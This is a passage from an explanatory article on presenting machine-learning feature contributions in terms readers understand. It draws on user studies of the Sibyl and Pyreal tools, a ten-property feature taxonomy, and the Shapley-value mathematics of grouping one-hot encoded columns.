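Age caused a different problem because the model used the child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no features for age bands, such as under one year or one to three years. A band could have a large contribution while the number had hardly any, which looked contradictory. In the what-if tool, a user could also change the age without changing the band, and so describe a child who could not exist. Zytek and colleagues merged the bands into a single category and summed their contributions. They also cut the default list to the ten features with the largest contributions, since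 many of the 461 features had weights at or near zero.

Rewording could not fix every problem. One screener was puzzled by the bar for the parents' missing dates of birth. The tool could hide that bar, but the explanation would then omit a factor that had affected the score.

Participants made 56 comments about what raised or lowered their trust in the model. The largest group, ten comments, came from screeners who trusted a score because it agreed with their own judgement. Trust is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. Reliance is also a poor guide, because the participants who knew least about child welfare relied on the model most. Non-experts said they had used it "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 per cent of cases, compared with 15.6 per cent for screeners.

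The Sibyl study belongs to the application-grounded level, because real screeners did a task that closely imitated their job. But Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the screeners made good decisions. The feature values were artificial, so no case had a true outcome to compare with the decision. The study also had no group that worked without the displays, and it did not compare the old wording with the new. The redesign is a reasonable response to the complaints, but its effect on screening decisions is unknown.

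### The same explanation in two formats

In the *Pyreal* paper, Zytek and colleagues tested familiar terms directly by keeping the model and the explanation method fixed and changing only the format. They recruited 94 people online and used two models, one that predicted California house prices and one that predicted whether a student would pass a Portuguese class. For each model, they prepared five charts of feature contributions and drew each chart twice, once in the model-ready format and once in terms meant for lay readers.

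Each participant saw the readable charts for one dataset and the model-ready charts for the other, so nobody could use a readable chart to interpret its model-ready version. Participants rated each chart from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful) and wrote what made it more or less useful. The study is human-grounded because they had no decision to make.

Zytek and colleagues divided participants by whether they had worked in real estate and by how they rated their own experience with data science, statistics or machine learning. The last row comes from Zytek's thesis, which adds the real-estate workers' ratings of the student charts.

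| Group | People | Charts rated | Readable format | Model-ready format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little data expertise, no real-estate work | 28 | Both datasets | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| High data expertise, no real-estate work | 36 | Both datasets | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Real-estate workers | 30 | Housing | 2.88 | 2.72 |
| Real-estate workers | 30 | Students | 2.95 | 2.96 |

People with little data expertise preferred the readable charts, calling about 40 per cent of them very or extremely useful, compared with about 20 per cent of the model-ready charts. But their average rating for the readable charts was only about the middle of the scale. Data experts rated the readable charts lower than the model-ready ones. Real-estate workers, who most resemble the estate agent in Zytek and colleagues' example, saw little difference.

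Zytek and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the formats in any group. A rough calculation gives some idea of what chance could do. Suppose that the gap between a person's two average ratings varies from one person to the next with a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the mean gap, which is the amount by which it would typically miss the true value, is then

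$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{28}} \approx 0.19 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{36}} \approx 0.17$$

for the people with little and with high data expertise. On that assumption, the first group's preference of 0.66 is about three and a half standard errors from zero, which chance would rarely produce. The data experts' reversal of 0.28 is less than two, so it could easily be noise. The real-estate workers' preference of 0.16 on the housing charts is weaker still. Each of them saw those charts in only one format, so the comparison is between two small groups of different people.

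The written comments explain the first group's ratings. Of the 23 people in that group who said what made a model-ready chart less useful, 21 had trouble with the features or their values. One asked "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" and another found it strange to see longitude and latitude separately. Only nine people reported any confusion about the features in the readable charts, mostly because they wanted more detail about how a feature was calculated or what it meant in context. One participant complained that a neighbourhood name was not an "accurate location".

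People also criticised the model's logic more often when they saw the readable charts, in seven comments compared with one for the model-ready charts. One objection was that median income affected the price too much. Both formats showed the same model, so the difference suggests that more people understood the readable charts well enough to criticise it. This is the nearest the study comes to measuring understanding, but it rests on eight comments. If such comments were equally likely in either format, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

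Readable charts still confused some real-estate workers. Thirteen of the 19 who commented on model-ready charts said they didn't understand the features or values, as did five of the ten who commented on readable ones. Three of those five seem to have thought the charts described single houses, and one couldn't see why there were 190 bedrooms. The study's instructions had said that each row was a block, but agents think about the house they are selling. "Bedrooms: 190" uses familiar words for a quantity that agents don't work with, and relabelling it couldn't make it describe one house.

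### Why data experts gave two different answers

In a follow-up study, Zytek and colleagues showed 20 new people the two versions of each explanation side by side and asked them to choose the more useful one. Each person judged ten pairs. The 12 with little machine-learning expertise chose the readable version in 110 of 120 pairs. The other eight chose it in 61 of 80 pairs, or 76.25 per cent (the paper prints 75.25).

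Data experts rated the readable format slightly lower when they saw one version at a time, but clearly preferred it when they saw both. Zytek's thesis suggests that the ratings were lower because the readable charts were made for people without data experience and left out the kind of precise features that experts are used to. Zytek also cites earlier work in which people with machine-learning expertise associated mathematical representations "with logic and intelligence". But if experts simply preferred mathematical-looking charts, they should also have chosen them when they saw both versions.

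Rating a single chart and comparing a pair require different judgements. A single rating can easily reflect a reader's opinion of the model, and Zytek reports that some participants marked charts down because they disagreed with the model's logic, despite instructions not to. Readable charts are more likely to be marked down for this reason, because readers have to understand the logic before they can disagree with it. In a pair, both charts show the same logic, so a low opinion of the model counts equally against both.

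A data expert may accept a standardised value as normal when it is shown on its own, but its disadvantage is obvious next to a plain count of bedrooms. However, showing both versions side by side also makes it easy to guess which one the researchers prefer, and some participants may have favoured it for that reason.

The sample was also small. Eight people made the 80 choices, and each person's ten choices are not independent. The total of 61 could have come from six people who always chose the readable chart and two who almost never did. The safest reading is that data experts have no consistent preference for either format, whereas people with little data experience preferred the readable one in both studies.

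Zytek's thesis includes a case study of users between these groups, data analysts who monitor wind turbines for the energy company Iberdrola. They are comfortable with engineered features but do not build models for a living. Two of them spent 40 minutes reviewing 20 turbines, using real historical data and a version of the Sibyl tool that predicted brake-pad failures.

Both analysts gave the display of feature contributions the top rating. The feature names followed their own team's vocabulary, but the values still meant little to them because each feature summarized a sensor signal over time. Different summaries of the same signal could have very different contributions, which confused the analysts much as the overlapping age features had confused screeners. They asked to see the original signals. When Zytek asked what they would pass on to the engineers, one analyst said they would include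 a list of the turbine components that seemed relevant. Components are much coarser than features, but engineers plan inspections by component.

### The cost of a new concept

Grouping features under broader labels may not help every user, even if components suit engineers better than features. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation *cognitive chunks*. A chunk can be a raw feature or a derived one that means something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diseases. An expert can take in that label as one item, while someone new to it has to learn the definition first.

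Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how demanding such learning is. They wrote fictional rules for which foods or medicines would suit an alien, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants used the rules for three tasks: predicting the system's recommendation, checking a recommendation, and saying whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter the result. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for six experiments, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long on any question.

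Two of the experiments varied the number of new concepts, using one, three or five. In half the questions, the rules defined a name for each concept and then used that name. In the other half, they spelled out the conditions every time. For example, a rule set might define "unsettled" as "rainy or grumpy" and then refer to unsettled aliens, or it might repeat "rainy or grumpy" in each rule.

Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, in both the food and the medicine versions, so going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds. Making the explanation longer added about ten seconds over the range tested, and repeating the same condition in more rules made no significant difference.

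Named concepts slowed people down by about eight seconds in the food version and 13 seconds in the medicine version. Lage and colleagues had predicted the opposite, since names make the rules shorter. They suggest that separate definitions may make an explanation harder to scan. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which tested only the checking task, reports the same unexpected result.

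None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed, so the harder explanations probably slowed them down rather than causing more errors. A screener with ten minutes per case might not have the extra time.

The experiments are a reason for caution about invented labels. Replacing a dozen columns with a "household stability index" makes the chart shorter but gives the reader a definition to learn. The experiments provide much less evidence about labels people already know, such as "San Bruno" for an estate agent, because Lage and colleagues deliberately excluded concepts of that sort. They cite Schmid and colleagues (2016), who found that recognisable concepts sometimes helped people work out a program's output faster.

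The results also matter for functionally grounded evaluation, because scoring explanations by length would favour the version with named concepts, which people took longer to use.

### Pictures and birds

In images, a familiar unit is usually a part of the picture or a property that people have a word for. People may not do better with explanations that use the parts a human would pick out.

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) have both people and a model classify image segments selected by either humans or explanation methods. Testing both is useful because a segment can help one classify the image but not the other. For example, a person may recognise a dog from its face while the model relies on the grass behind it. A picture of the face would then be easy to understand but would explain the model poorly.

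People do seem to like explanations in terms of parts. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The participants ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to professional ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it every day. In hour-long sessions they looked at four mock-ups of how the app might explain an identification:

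- a heatmap over the photograph
- a set of example pictures
- an explanation in terms of concepts, or recognisable properties of the bird
- a comparison with prototypes, or typical parts of birds from other pictures

Participants preferred the concept and prototype explanations, which they found closer to the way people reason and explain things. They also thought these would be the most useful for goals such as learning to identify birds themselves, judging when to believe the app, and taking photographs that it could identify more easily. All 20 participants wanted practical information more than technical details about the system.

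Unlike most of the Pyreal volunteers, these participants were real users with real purposes. But the researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so the mock-ups did not describe how the app identified birds. The interviews therefore show which kind of explanation bird-watchers would welcome, but not whether it would help them catch a wrong identification. Testing that would require explanations connected to the model.

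### Measuring decisions

An explanation that people like can still make their decisions worse. Lage and colleagues cite Bussone and colleagues' (2015) study of clinical software, in which very detailed explanations increased users' trust but also led them to rely on the system too much. Users given short explanations or none relied on the system less but also trusted it less. If familiar terms make an explanation more persuasive, they could also lead to over-reliance, which neither a usefulness rating nor a paired choice would detect.

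To address this, researchers could give some staff readable explanations and others explanations in the model's format, then compare the results. Zytek reports that such a trial was hard to arrange. Child welfare supervisors were uneasy about giving the tool to only half of the screeners, because the rest would lack information that might protect a child. The county never put the tool into use because nobody could commit to maintaining software that its technical staff did not know.

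A trial in the wind-turbine case would raise fewer ethical difficulties, but it might have to run for years to detect a difference in brake-pad failures, which happen about once a month across all the turbines. Zytek proposes instead to count how many of the analysts' alerts the maintenance engineers consider worth investigating. The company already tracks that figure and has found that it correlates with how efficiently the turbines run. In the 40-minute session, neither analyst found enough in the tool to send an urgent alert, and one said they would leave the explanations out of their reports until colleagues trusted the system more.

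Forward simulation would be much easier to run. A researcher could show estate agents an explanation of one block's predicted price in either format, then ask them to predict the model's price for a similar block in another neighbourhood. The researcher could check their answers against the model's output, without waiting for a sale or withholding anything from a family. The study would not show whether the agents made better offers, but it would distinguish those who understood the chart from those who only liked it.

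## Choosing terms for a particular reader

A developer who decides to use the reader's terms still has to choose them, and the word "interpretable" is too vague to help. "Age in standard deviations" uses ordinary words, yet few people could say what a value of −0.4 means. In the child welfare model, it was clear what the missing dates of birth meant, but not why they were relevant. Zytek and colleagues therefore replaced the word with a list of ten properties, which a developer can use to work out what a particular reader needs and why a feature confuses people.

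### Ten properties

Predictive, model-compatible and model-ready features matter mostly to people who build models. Decision makers and the people they make decisions about are more likely to need readable, human-worded and understandable features. Any of these groups may want features with the other four properties.

| Property | Meaning | A feature that has it | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
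| Predictive | It correlates with what the model predicts | Median income, for house prices | A block's row number in the spreadsheet |
| Model-compatible | The model can accept it without an error | "Near bay" as a 0 or 1 | "Near bay" as text, for a linear regression |
| Model-ready | It is in the exact form the model was trained on | Standardised income | Income in dollars, for the same model |
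| Readable | Its words and codes are familiar to the reader | "Mother is missing date of birth" | `M_miss_DOB` |
| Human-worded | It uses the reader's most natural phrasing | "Gender: male" | "Gender is male: true" |
| Understandable | It is a real-world quantity the reader can reason about | Age | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Colour, for a car's top speed |
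| Abstract concept | It combines other features into a broader idea | Participation in an online course | Hours of video watched |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | Average pulse, shown with the recording | A car's "quality" score with no source given |
| Simulatable | The reader knows enough to recompute it | "Total miles travelled per year" | "Yearly miles travelled", which could be a total, an average or a trend |

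A model-ready feature is always model-compatible, a human-worded feature is always readable, and a simulatable feature is always trackable. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, "test grade over time" is trackable because it clearly comes from a student's test grades, but it isn't simulatable. It could mean the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average, so a reader couldn't recompute it.

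Predictive and meaningful features often overlap, but neither property implies the other. If faster cars happened to come in similar colours, colour would predict speed without being a sensible explanation for it. A feature can also seem relevant but have no predictive value.

Many researchers use "simulatable" for whole models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, calls a model simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. For a feature to be simulatable, the reader only has to be able to recompute that one input, no matter how complicated the model is.

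Zytek and colleagues illustrate the list with an imaginary regression model that predicts a car's top speed and was trained on normalised data, meaning numbers converted to a common scale. Plain horsepower is readable, human-worded, understandable, meaningful and predictive. It isn't model-ready, though, because the model would accept it without an error but probably make a wrong prediction. Normalised horsepower is model-ready but no longer understandable. "Color is blue" is readable and model-ready but not human-worded, since a person would just say "blue". The engineered feature `x12` is predictive and model-ready but has none of the properties a driver would want.

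Some of these ratings are debatable. Zytek and colleagues mark normalised horsepower as human-worded, though few drivers would talk about a car that way. They also mark "color" as understandable and "color is blue" as not, though anyone can tell whether a car is blue. Two developers could easily fill in the grid differently, so it is safer to have the intended readers fill it in.

### What four groups of experts asked for

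The security analysts needed trackable features, ones they could trace back to the raw network logs, because only those logs showed which domains a machine had contacted. The developers had difficulty selecting the log lines that each feature value came from.

Zytek and colleagues worked with six clinicians, who had an average of 17.5 years' experience, on predicting five types of complication after heart surgery. Many of the model's features summarised a signal over time, such as a patient's average pulse. Zewe (2022) reports in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* that the clinicians didn't understand how these summaries were computed and wanted to see the original values to spot anomalies. An average of 80 beats a minute could come from a steady pulse of 80 or from one that swung between 50 and 110. Zytek and colleagues concluded that the clinicians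 needed simulatable features, which the team could provide by linking each summary to the recording.

Six satellite operators were using a model to find anomalies in sensor readings. The charts showed estimates for missing readings in the same way as real measurements, which confused the operators, so they asked the team to mark the estimates. Zytek and colleagues treat this as another form of trackability, because an estimated value can't be traced back to a measurement. Without the marks, the operators could waste time investigating an odd reading that was only an estimate.

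People who design and teach large online courses had records of problem-set grades, hours of video watched and numbers of forum posts. They found these more useful when developers grouped related measures under terms such as "participation" and "achievement", but they also needed to know which measures each term combined.

Averaging made the data less useful to the clinicians, but combining it helped the course staff. This is probably because a clinician is looking for something unusual in one patient, which a summary can hide, while an instructor wants an overview of many students. A developer can't tell from the data alone whether a summary will help, since both groups had detailed records of individuals over time.

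These accounts come from the researchers who built the tools, and they report what experts asked for or found confusing. They don't include measurements of whether the surgeons or operators made better decisions once they had the features they wanted.

### Finding out what a reader needs

A developer can start by watching people do the job without the model. In the child welfare project, Zytek and her collaborators spent two days observing how screeners made decisions. The screeners weighed "risk factors" against "protective factors" and found "factor" more familiar than "feature", so the tool used their terms instead of "positive features" and "negative features". Those could have been badly misunderstood, because a "positive" feature raised the model's estimate of the risk to a child.

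The next step is to test draft wording on realistic cases. Zytek's team revised mock-ups of the tool with screeners over five months, but some confusion about features appeared only when people used the tool on simulated cases. Interviews probably miss such problems because people can recognise every word in a label and still not know what to do with it. The team first tried the tool on people with no screening experience, so that screeners didn't have to spend their limited time finding basic faults in the interface.

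No single wording will suit everyone who uses a tool. For the wind-turbine analysts, the team kept engineered features that would have been too technical for screeners. The analysts had helped choose the feature names, but it came up in one feedback session that later users might prefer other terms. The team added a page where users could rename and regroup the features.

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire that, unlike interviews, produces a score developers can compare across features. Readers rate how far they agree with eight statements about a numerical feature or nine about a categorical one. Some statements cover whether they know what the feature represents and can make sense of its values. Others cover whether the feature is important for the outcome and whether the model should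 use it.

Rossberg and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 1,440 people, each of whom rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. The answers formed two groups, one about the feature itself and one about its relation to the outcome. The two groups had a correlation of roughly 0.5 for numerical features and 0.7 for categorical ones, but a single overall score fitted the answers much worse than two separate scores. This supports Zytek and colleagues' distinction between understandable and meaningful features.

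The second group of statements doesn't measure exactly what Zytek and colleagues call "meaningful", because one is about whether it is fair for the feature to influence the outcome. Someone who understands why a lender uses postcodes but thinks it unjust would give that statement a low rating. A developer should ask a follow-up question when these statements get low scores, because rewording the feature won't help if the objection is moral. The questionnaire also records how well people think they understand a feature, and they may overestimate their understanding.

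It can still reveal problems that a developer would overlook. In a later study, Rossberg and colleagues used it on a set of health measurements, and "hearing (right)" scored comparatively low. They suggest the units may have been the problem. Developers should therefore show readers a feature's values along with its name.

Finally, the developer should record which properties are required and which are only desirable, in case they can't provide them all. One way to decide is to ask what could go wrong without each one. A surgeon who can't trace an average pulse back to the recording may miss a dangerous episode, so trackability is required. Natural wording is only desirable, because someone who reads medical abbreviations all day can manage without it.

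### One forest patch in three forms

The forest-cover data illustrates these choices. Each row describes a 30-by-30-metre patch of Roosevelt National Forest in Colorado, and the model predicts what type of forest grows there. Zytek and colleagues use the patch below as an example.

| Information | Original | Model-ready | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 3,179 m | 0.784 when standardised, or "medium (2,525–3,192 m)" when binned | Subalpine |
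| Nearest surface water | 450 m away horizontally and 56 m vertically | Two standardised numbers | 453 m away |
| Sunlight at the summer solstice | Hillshade index of 156 at 9 am, 231 at noon and 211 at 3 pm | Three standardised numbers | Light level: high |

The single distance to water comes from Pythagoras's theorem, which gives the straight-line distance from the horizontal and vertical ones:

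$$\sqrt{450^2 + 56^2} = \sqrt{205{,}636} \approx 453$$

A forester can take in one distance faster than two, and can recompute it if the explanation gives the formula. But the formula gives the same result whether the water is 56 metres above the patch or 56 metres below it. If that difference matters to the forester's decision, the original two distances are better.

The table puts elevation into bands in two ways. The "medium" band is an equal-width bin of about 667 metres. Its boundaries mean nothing to a forester because they depend on the range of the data, and they would move if someone added a higher mountain. The patch is 13 metres below the top of the band, so a slightly higher patch with the same trees would have a different label.

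"Subalpine" is an example of *semantic binning*, which uses distinctions that people already make. It is one of Colorado's life zones, bands of elevation with their own typical vegetation. The zone's boundary can also separate two similar patches, but it marks a change that foresters recognise. The term also suggests a reason for the prediction, since the zones are associated with different kinds of trees. For a reader who doesn't know the zones, 3,179 metres would be clearer.

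The light level is an abstract concept based on the sum of the three hillshade values. For the first patch, the sum is 156 + 231 + 211 = 598, which is labelled "high". A second patch in the same data has a sum of 644 and is also "high", while a third has 444 and is "medium". The boundary between "medium" and "high" must lie between 444 and 598, but Zytek and colleagues don't give it, so a reader couldn't recompute the label. The label also doesn't show that the first patch has a morning value of 156 and the second 228, a difference that could matter to someone studying where snow melts early.

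A developer can mix terms from different columns of the table. For a forester, they could write "subalpine (3,179 m)", give one distance to water and keep the three light readings.

### Where the list falls short

Zytek and colleagues call their list partial. They drew it from five projects, mostly with professionals who used predictions in their work, and deliberately left out some properties. One is whether a feature is *actionable*, meaning that someone can change it. A rejected borrower may find "length of residence" readable, understandable and meaningful but be unable to change it before the next application. Another is whether the feature causes the outcome, which people need to know if they want to change that outcome. A feature can have all ten listed properties without being a cause.

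The "meaningful" property depends on what readers already believe. This suited the child welfare screeners, who trusted their own way of working. But experts can be wrong about what matters, so it is safer to investigate a feature they rate low for meaningfulness than to drop it. The feature may reflect an error in the data, a coincidence or something the experts didn't know.

Properties can also conflict. The imaginary car's "quality" score is readable, understandable, meaningful and predictive, but it is neither trackable nor simulatable unless the developer explains how it was made. Readability can conflict with privacy when a plain label would reveal sensitive information about someone. Zytek and colleagues found this concern in two of the 106 papers they reviewed.

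Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026), in *xMICD*, found a similar conflict when they used five of the properties to compare ways of representing hospital diagnoses. Hospitals record diagnoses with thousands of standard codes. A developer can sort these into disease groups and record whether a patient has any diagnosis in each group. Clinicians can easily understand these features, but models usually predicted better with *embeddings*, which here turned the codes into 1,024 unlabelled numbers that meant nothing to a clinician.

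The xMICD method represents each patient by a score for every disease group, so every feature has a medical name. It first measures how similar each of the patient's codes is to a representative code from each group. For each code, it rescales these similarities so that the closest group gets 1 and the most distant gets 0. Each group's final score is the highest it received from any of the patient's codes. With enough groups, models using these scores performed about as well as models using embeddings.

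A patient can have a high score for a disease group without having any disease in it. One version of the method used individual codes instead of groups, and one feature that helped it predict deaths in intensive care was similarity to the code for a "do not resuscitate" order. A patient could score high on it without having such an order, and a doctor who read only the label could make a serious mistake. The explanation would need to say "diagnoses similar to those of patients with a do-not-resuscitate order", or leave the feature out. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn against reading the scores literally. They rated the features themselves and didn't test whether clinicians interpreted them correctly.

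### Building the model on the chosen terms

Once developers know which features people understand, they can train the model on those. Zewe quotes Zytek as saying that this made an "almost negligible" difference to the performance of the child welfare model, but gives no figures.

Rossberg and colleagues give figures for two datasets, one about telephone customers who switch provider and one about smokers. For each dataset, they took the eight or nine features most useful for prediction and kept the five that scored best on their questionnaire. They compared a model using these five with one using the five most useful features regardless of clarity. For smoking, choosing by questionnaire score replaced two blood measurements with age and weight.

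Choosing clearer features changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on both datasets. But limiting the models to five features may have lowered accuracy considerably on the smoking data. Both five-feature models were about 75 per cent accurate there, compared with 83 per cent for a model with all 24 features. (These figures average the accuracy for smokers and non-smokers.) On the telephone data, the five-feature models did no worse than the full one.

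Sixty people compared explanations from the two five-feature models and picked the explanation they understood better. They chose the model with clearer features in 185 of 300 comparisons for telephone customers and 200 of 300 for smoking. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the models. As in the Pyreal experiments, people showed a clearer preference when they could see both versions. Neither group had to show that they understood the explanations.

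A developer can run the same comparison on their own data, as long as they include the full model. If a short list of clear features predicts about as well as the full model, the explanation needs little or no translation. If the short list performs as poorly as those in the smoking data, the developer will usually want to keep the full model and translate its explanations.

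## Translating feature contributions back into readable features

An estate agent wants one bar labelled "Ocean proximity: near bay", but the explanation algorithm returns separate contributions for `ocean_prox_nearbay`, `ocean_prox_inland` and the other encoded columns. An *explanation transform* converts an explanation in one feature space into the corresponding explanation in another. The conversion is trivial for some preparation steps, but for others developers commonly use a shortcut that can change the result.

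### Pyreal's pipeline

Zytek and colleagues built Pyreal because developers were writing these conversions by hand, with new code for every new explanation method or preparation step. The library works in five steps:

1. It converts the original data to the algorithm-ready format.
2. It runs the explanation algorithm. Most algorithms call the model many times, and Pyreal converts the data to the model-ready format before each call.
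3. It takes the explanation back to the original feature space by undoing the preparation that made the data harder to read.
4. It takes the explanation on to the interpretable feature space, for instance by replacing two coordinates with a neighbourhood.
5. If the explanation is local, it also converts the case's own data to the interpretable format, so that the chart can print "San Bruno" beside the bar.

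The developer gives Pyreal each preparation step as a *transformer*, a piece of code with up to three operations: transforming data, undoing the step on an explanation, and applying the step to an explanation. In the guide to Pyreal, steps 1, 2 and 5 transform data, step 3 undoes preparation on the explanation, and step 4 applies the readable terms to it.

Three true-or-false flags control when a transformer runs. The `model` flag means that the model can't predict without the step, and the `interpret` flag means that the step makes data easier to read. The house-price example has three transformers:

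| Preparation step | `model` | `interpret` | What happens to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in missing values | True | True | Pyreal keeps the filled-in values |
| One-hot encode ocean proximity | True | False | Pyreal undoes the encoding |
| Look up the neighbourhood | False | True | Pyreal applies the lookup at the end |

The flags need to be chosen carefully. The developer has marked the filled-in values as readable, so the agent would see a guessed number of bedrooms displayed like a real count. The same problem confused the satellite operators.

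The third flag, `algorithm`, means that the explanation algorithm needs the step too. It defaults to the value of `model`. According to Pyreal's reference manual, a step with `model` on and `algorithm` off runs only when the algorithm requests a prediction. Permutation importance needs this setting for one-hot encoding so that it can shuffle whole neighbourhood names.

A transformer doesn't need all three operations. For example, Pyreal has no operation for one-hot encoding an explanation, because users would have no reason to encode a readable value such as "near bay". Other conversions are impossible, such as dividing a contribution among features that a developer has merged. Pyreal skips a missing operation if later steps can run without it. Otherwise, it stops and returns the explanation in the last format it reached.

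### A rule for each preparation step

The right conversion depends on the type of explanation as well as the preparation step. A contribution chart attaches a number to each feature, and the developer has to decide what happens to those numbers. An *example-based* explanation shows whole cases, such as similar blocks, or a *counterfactual*, which is an altered version of the case that would get a different prediction. Each example is itself a row of data, so converting it mostly means converting the data. Zytek and colleagues give these rules:

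| Preparation step | Feature contributions | Example-based explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding | Add up the contributions of the columns | Turn the columns back into a category |
| Standardising | Leave unchanged | Restore the original units with the saved mean and standard deviation |
| Feature selection | Give each dropped feature a contribution of 0 | Set each dropped feature to "any" |
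| Binning | Give the original value its bin's contribution | Leave the bin and state its limits |
| Merging categories | Give the original category the merged category's contribution | Leave the merged category and list its members |

Whether a dropped feature should get a contribution of zero depends on how the explanation treats unknown features, even though the model never received the dropped one. The Shapley formula uses the model's expected output when only some features are known, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two main ways to calculate it. *Marginal* values fill in the unknown features from reference data, regardless of what is known. *Conditional* values fill them in to match what is known, so that a block with a high income gets the sort of houses that such blocks usually have. The two agree only if the features are independent.

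Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that a feature with a weight of zero in a linear model always has a marginal contribution of zero. Its conditional contribution can be nonzero, because the feature may carry information about others that the model uses. Pyreal's rule is therefore right for marginal values but only sometimes right for conditional ones.

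The rules for bins and merged categories give a correct number that readers can easily misunderstand. Suppose a developer merged "near bay" and "near ocean" into "coastal" before training, and "coastal" raised the predicted price by $8,000. The chart will show that being near the bay raised it by $8,000. An agent could reasonably conclude that the model predicts higher prices near the bay than near the open ocean, when it receives the same value, "coastal", for both. A label such as "near bay (counted as coastal)" would prevent this.

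Merging a feature's categories before training can also shift importance to other features. Hwang and colleagues merged racial categories in several ways, trained a new classifier each time, and found that the average SHAP value of race fell in every case while other features gained importance. Putting each person's recorded race back on the chart would not restore the importance that race lost.

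### Scaling

One person in Zytek and colleagues' survey wanted to know what "−0.58 bedrooms" meant. If blocks have an average of 538 bedrooms, with a standard deviation of 421, the answer is

$$538 + 421 \times (-0.58) \approx 294$$

So the block has about 294 bedrooms. The developer replaces −0.58 with 294 on the chart and leaves the bar exactly as it was.

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that the bar doesn't need to change. Each of the two numbers can be calculated from the other, so the model's expected output is the same whichever one is known, and the Shapley formula uses only expected outputs. The proof covers any smooth, reversible change to a single feature, including taking a logarithm.

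It applies to one fixed model in two formats. A new model trained on the logarithm of income will usually make different predictions, so its feature contributions will usually differ too.

A model's weights change with the units. The linear rule from earlier subtracted $5,000 per standard deviation of population, which is $4.42 per resident. For a block of 1,703 people, 278 above the average, both weights give a contribution of about −$1,228.

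### When adding up contributions changes the answer

Pyreal adds together the contributions of one-hot columns. Zytek and colleagues treat location the same way in the hand-written code they compare with Pyreal, adding the contributions of latitude and longitude to get the neighbourhood's contribution. The total over all features is still correct, but the neighbourhood's share of it may be wrong.

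The cause is *interaction*, the part of a group's effect that no smaller group within it accounts for. In the earlier price example, location raised the expected price by 60 when it was the only feature known, and income lowered it by 10. Together they raised it by 40 instead of 50, so their interaction was −10. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, write the Shapley value in terms of these interactions:

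$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}$$

Here $\Delta(T)$ is the interaction among the features in the group *T*, and |*T*| is the number of features in it. For a single feature, $\Delta$ is its effect when nothing else is known. Each feature gets an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, so location gets 60 − 5 = 55 and income gets −10 − 5 = −15, as before.

Now suppose that latitude, longitude and income add 12 to the expected price when all three are known, and nothing otherwise. A decision tree can behave much like this if it checks whether a block lies in a certain rectangle on the map and then whether its income is high. The three features share the interaction of 12 equally, so each gets 4. Adding the contributions of latitude and longitude gives 8 for the neighbourhood, compared with 4 for income.

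If the neighbourhood enters the calculation as one feature, the interaction is split between two features, which get 6 each. The model and the prediction are the same, but the neighbourhood's contribution falls by a quarter and income's rises by half.

In general, take an interaction among *t* features, *k* of which belong to the group. Adding up gives the group *k* of the *t* shares. Treating it as one player leaves *t* − *k* outside features plus the group, so the group gets one share out of *t* − *k* + 1, a result that Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, in *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, also derive. The gap between the two shares is

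$$\frac{k}{t} - \frac{1}{t-k+1} = \frac{(k-1)(t-k)}{t\,(t-k+1)}$$

The gap is zero if only one member of the group takes part (*k* = 1) or if no outside feature does (*k* = *t*). Otherwise, adding up the columns' contributions gives the group a larger share than treating it as one player. The gap grows quickly with the number of columns. If an interaction joins income with all five columns of a one-hot category, the category gets five sixths of the interaction's contribution when its columns are added up and half when it is treated as one player.

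The choice of method can change which reason comes first. Suppose income also adds 1 by itself. Adding up then gives location 8 and income 5, while the one-player method gives location 6 and income 7. An American lender that must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons could send a different letter depending on which method its software used.

### Which number to report

Amoukou and colleagues start from the principle that the way a developer encodes a feature shouldn't affect its contribution. They prove that, for conditional values, treating a category's encoded columns as one player gives the category and the other features the values they would have had without encoding. Adding up the columns' separate values generally gets both the category's value and the other features' values wrong. Filom and colleagues prove the corresponding result for marginal values and call adding up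 a "common misconception".

Adding up the contributions of the columns that encode a category can produce large errors. Amoukou and colleagues tested a model in which a category determined the weights on three numerical features. The sum often had the wrong sign, so a category that had raised the prediction appeared to have lowered it. They designed this model so that the category interacted strongly with the other features, and the errors may be smaller in a typical model.

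Separate one-hot columns can also produce impossible rows in SHAP, as they do in permutation importance. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids both problems by explaining the preparation steps and the model as one unit, so race gets a single contribution and there are no columns to add up. Turning off Pyreal's `algorithm` flag for the encoding should have the same effect, as long as the explanation algorithm accepts categories.

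Latitude and longitude are a harder case because they were separate features in the original data, so neither total is the "true" one that encoding disturbed. The choice depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Method | Question it answers | Location | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
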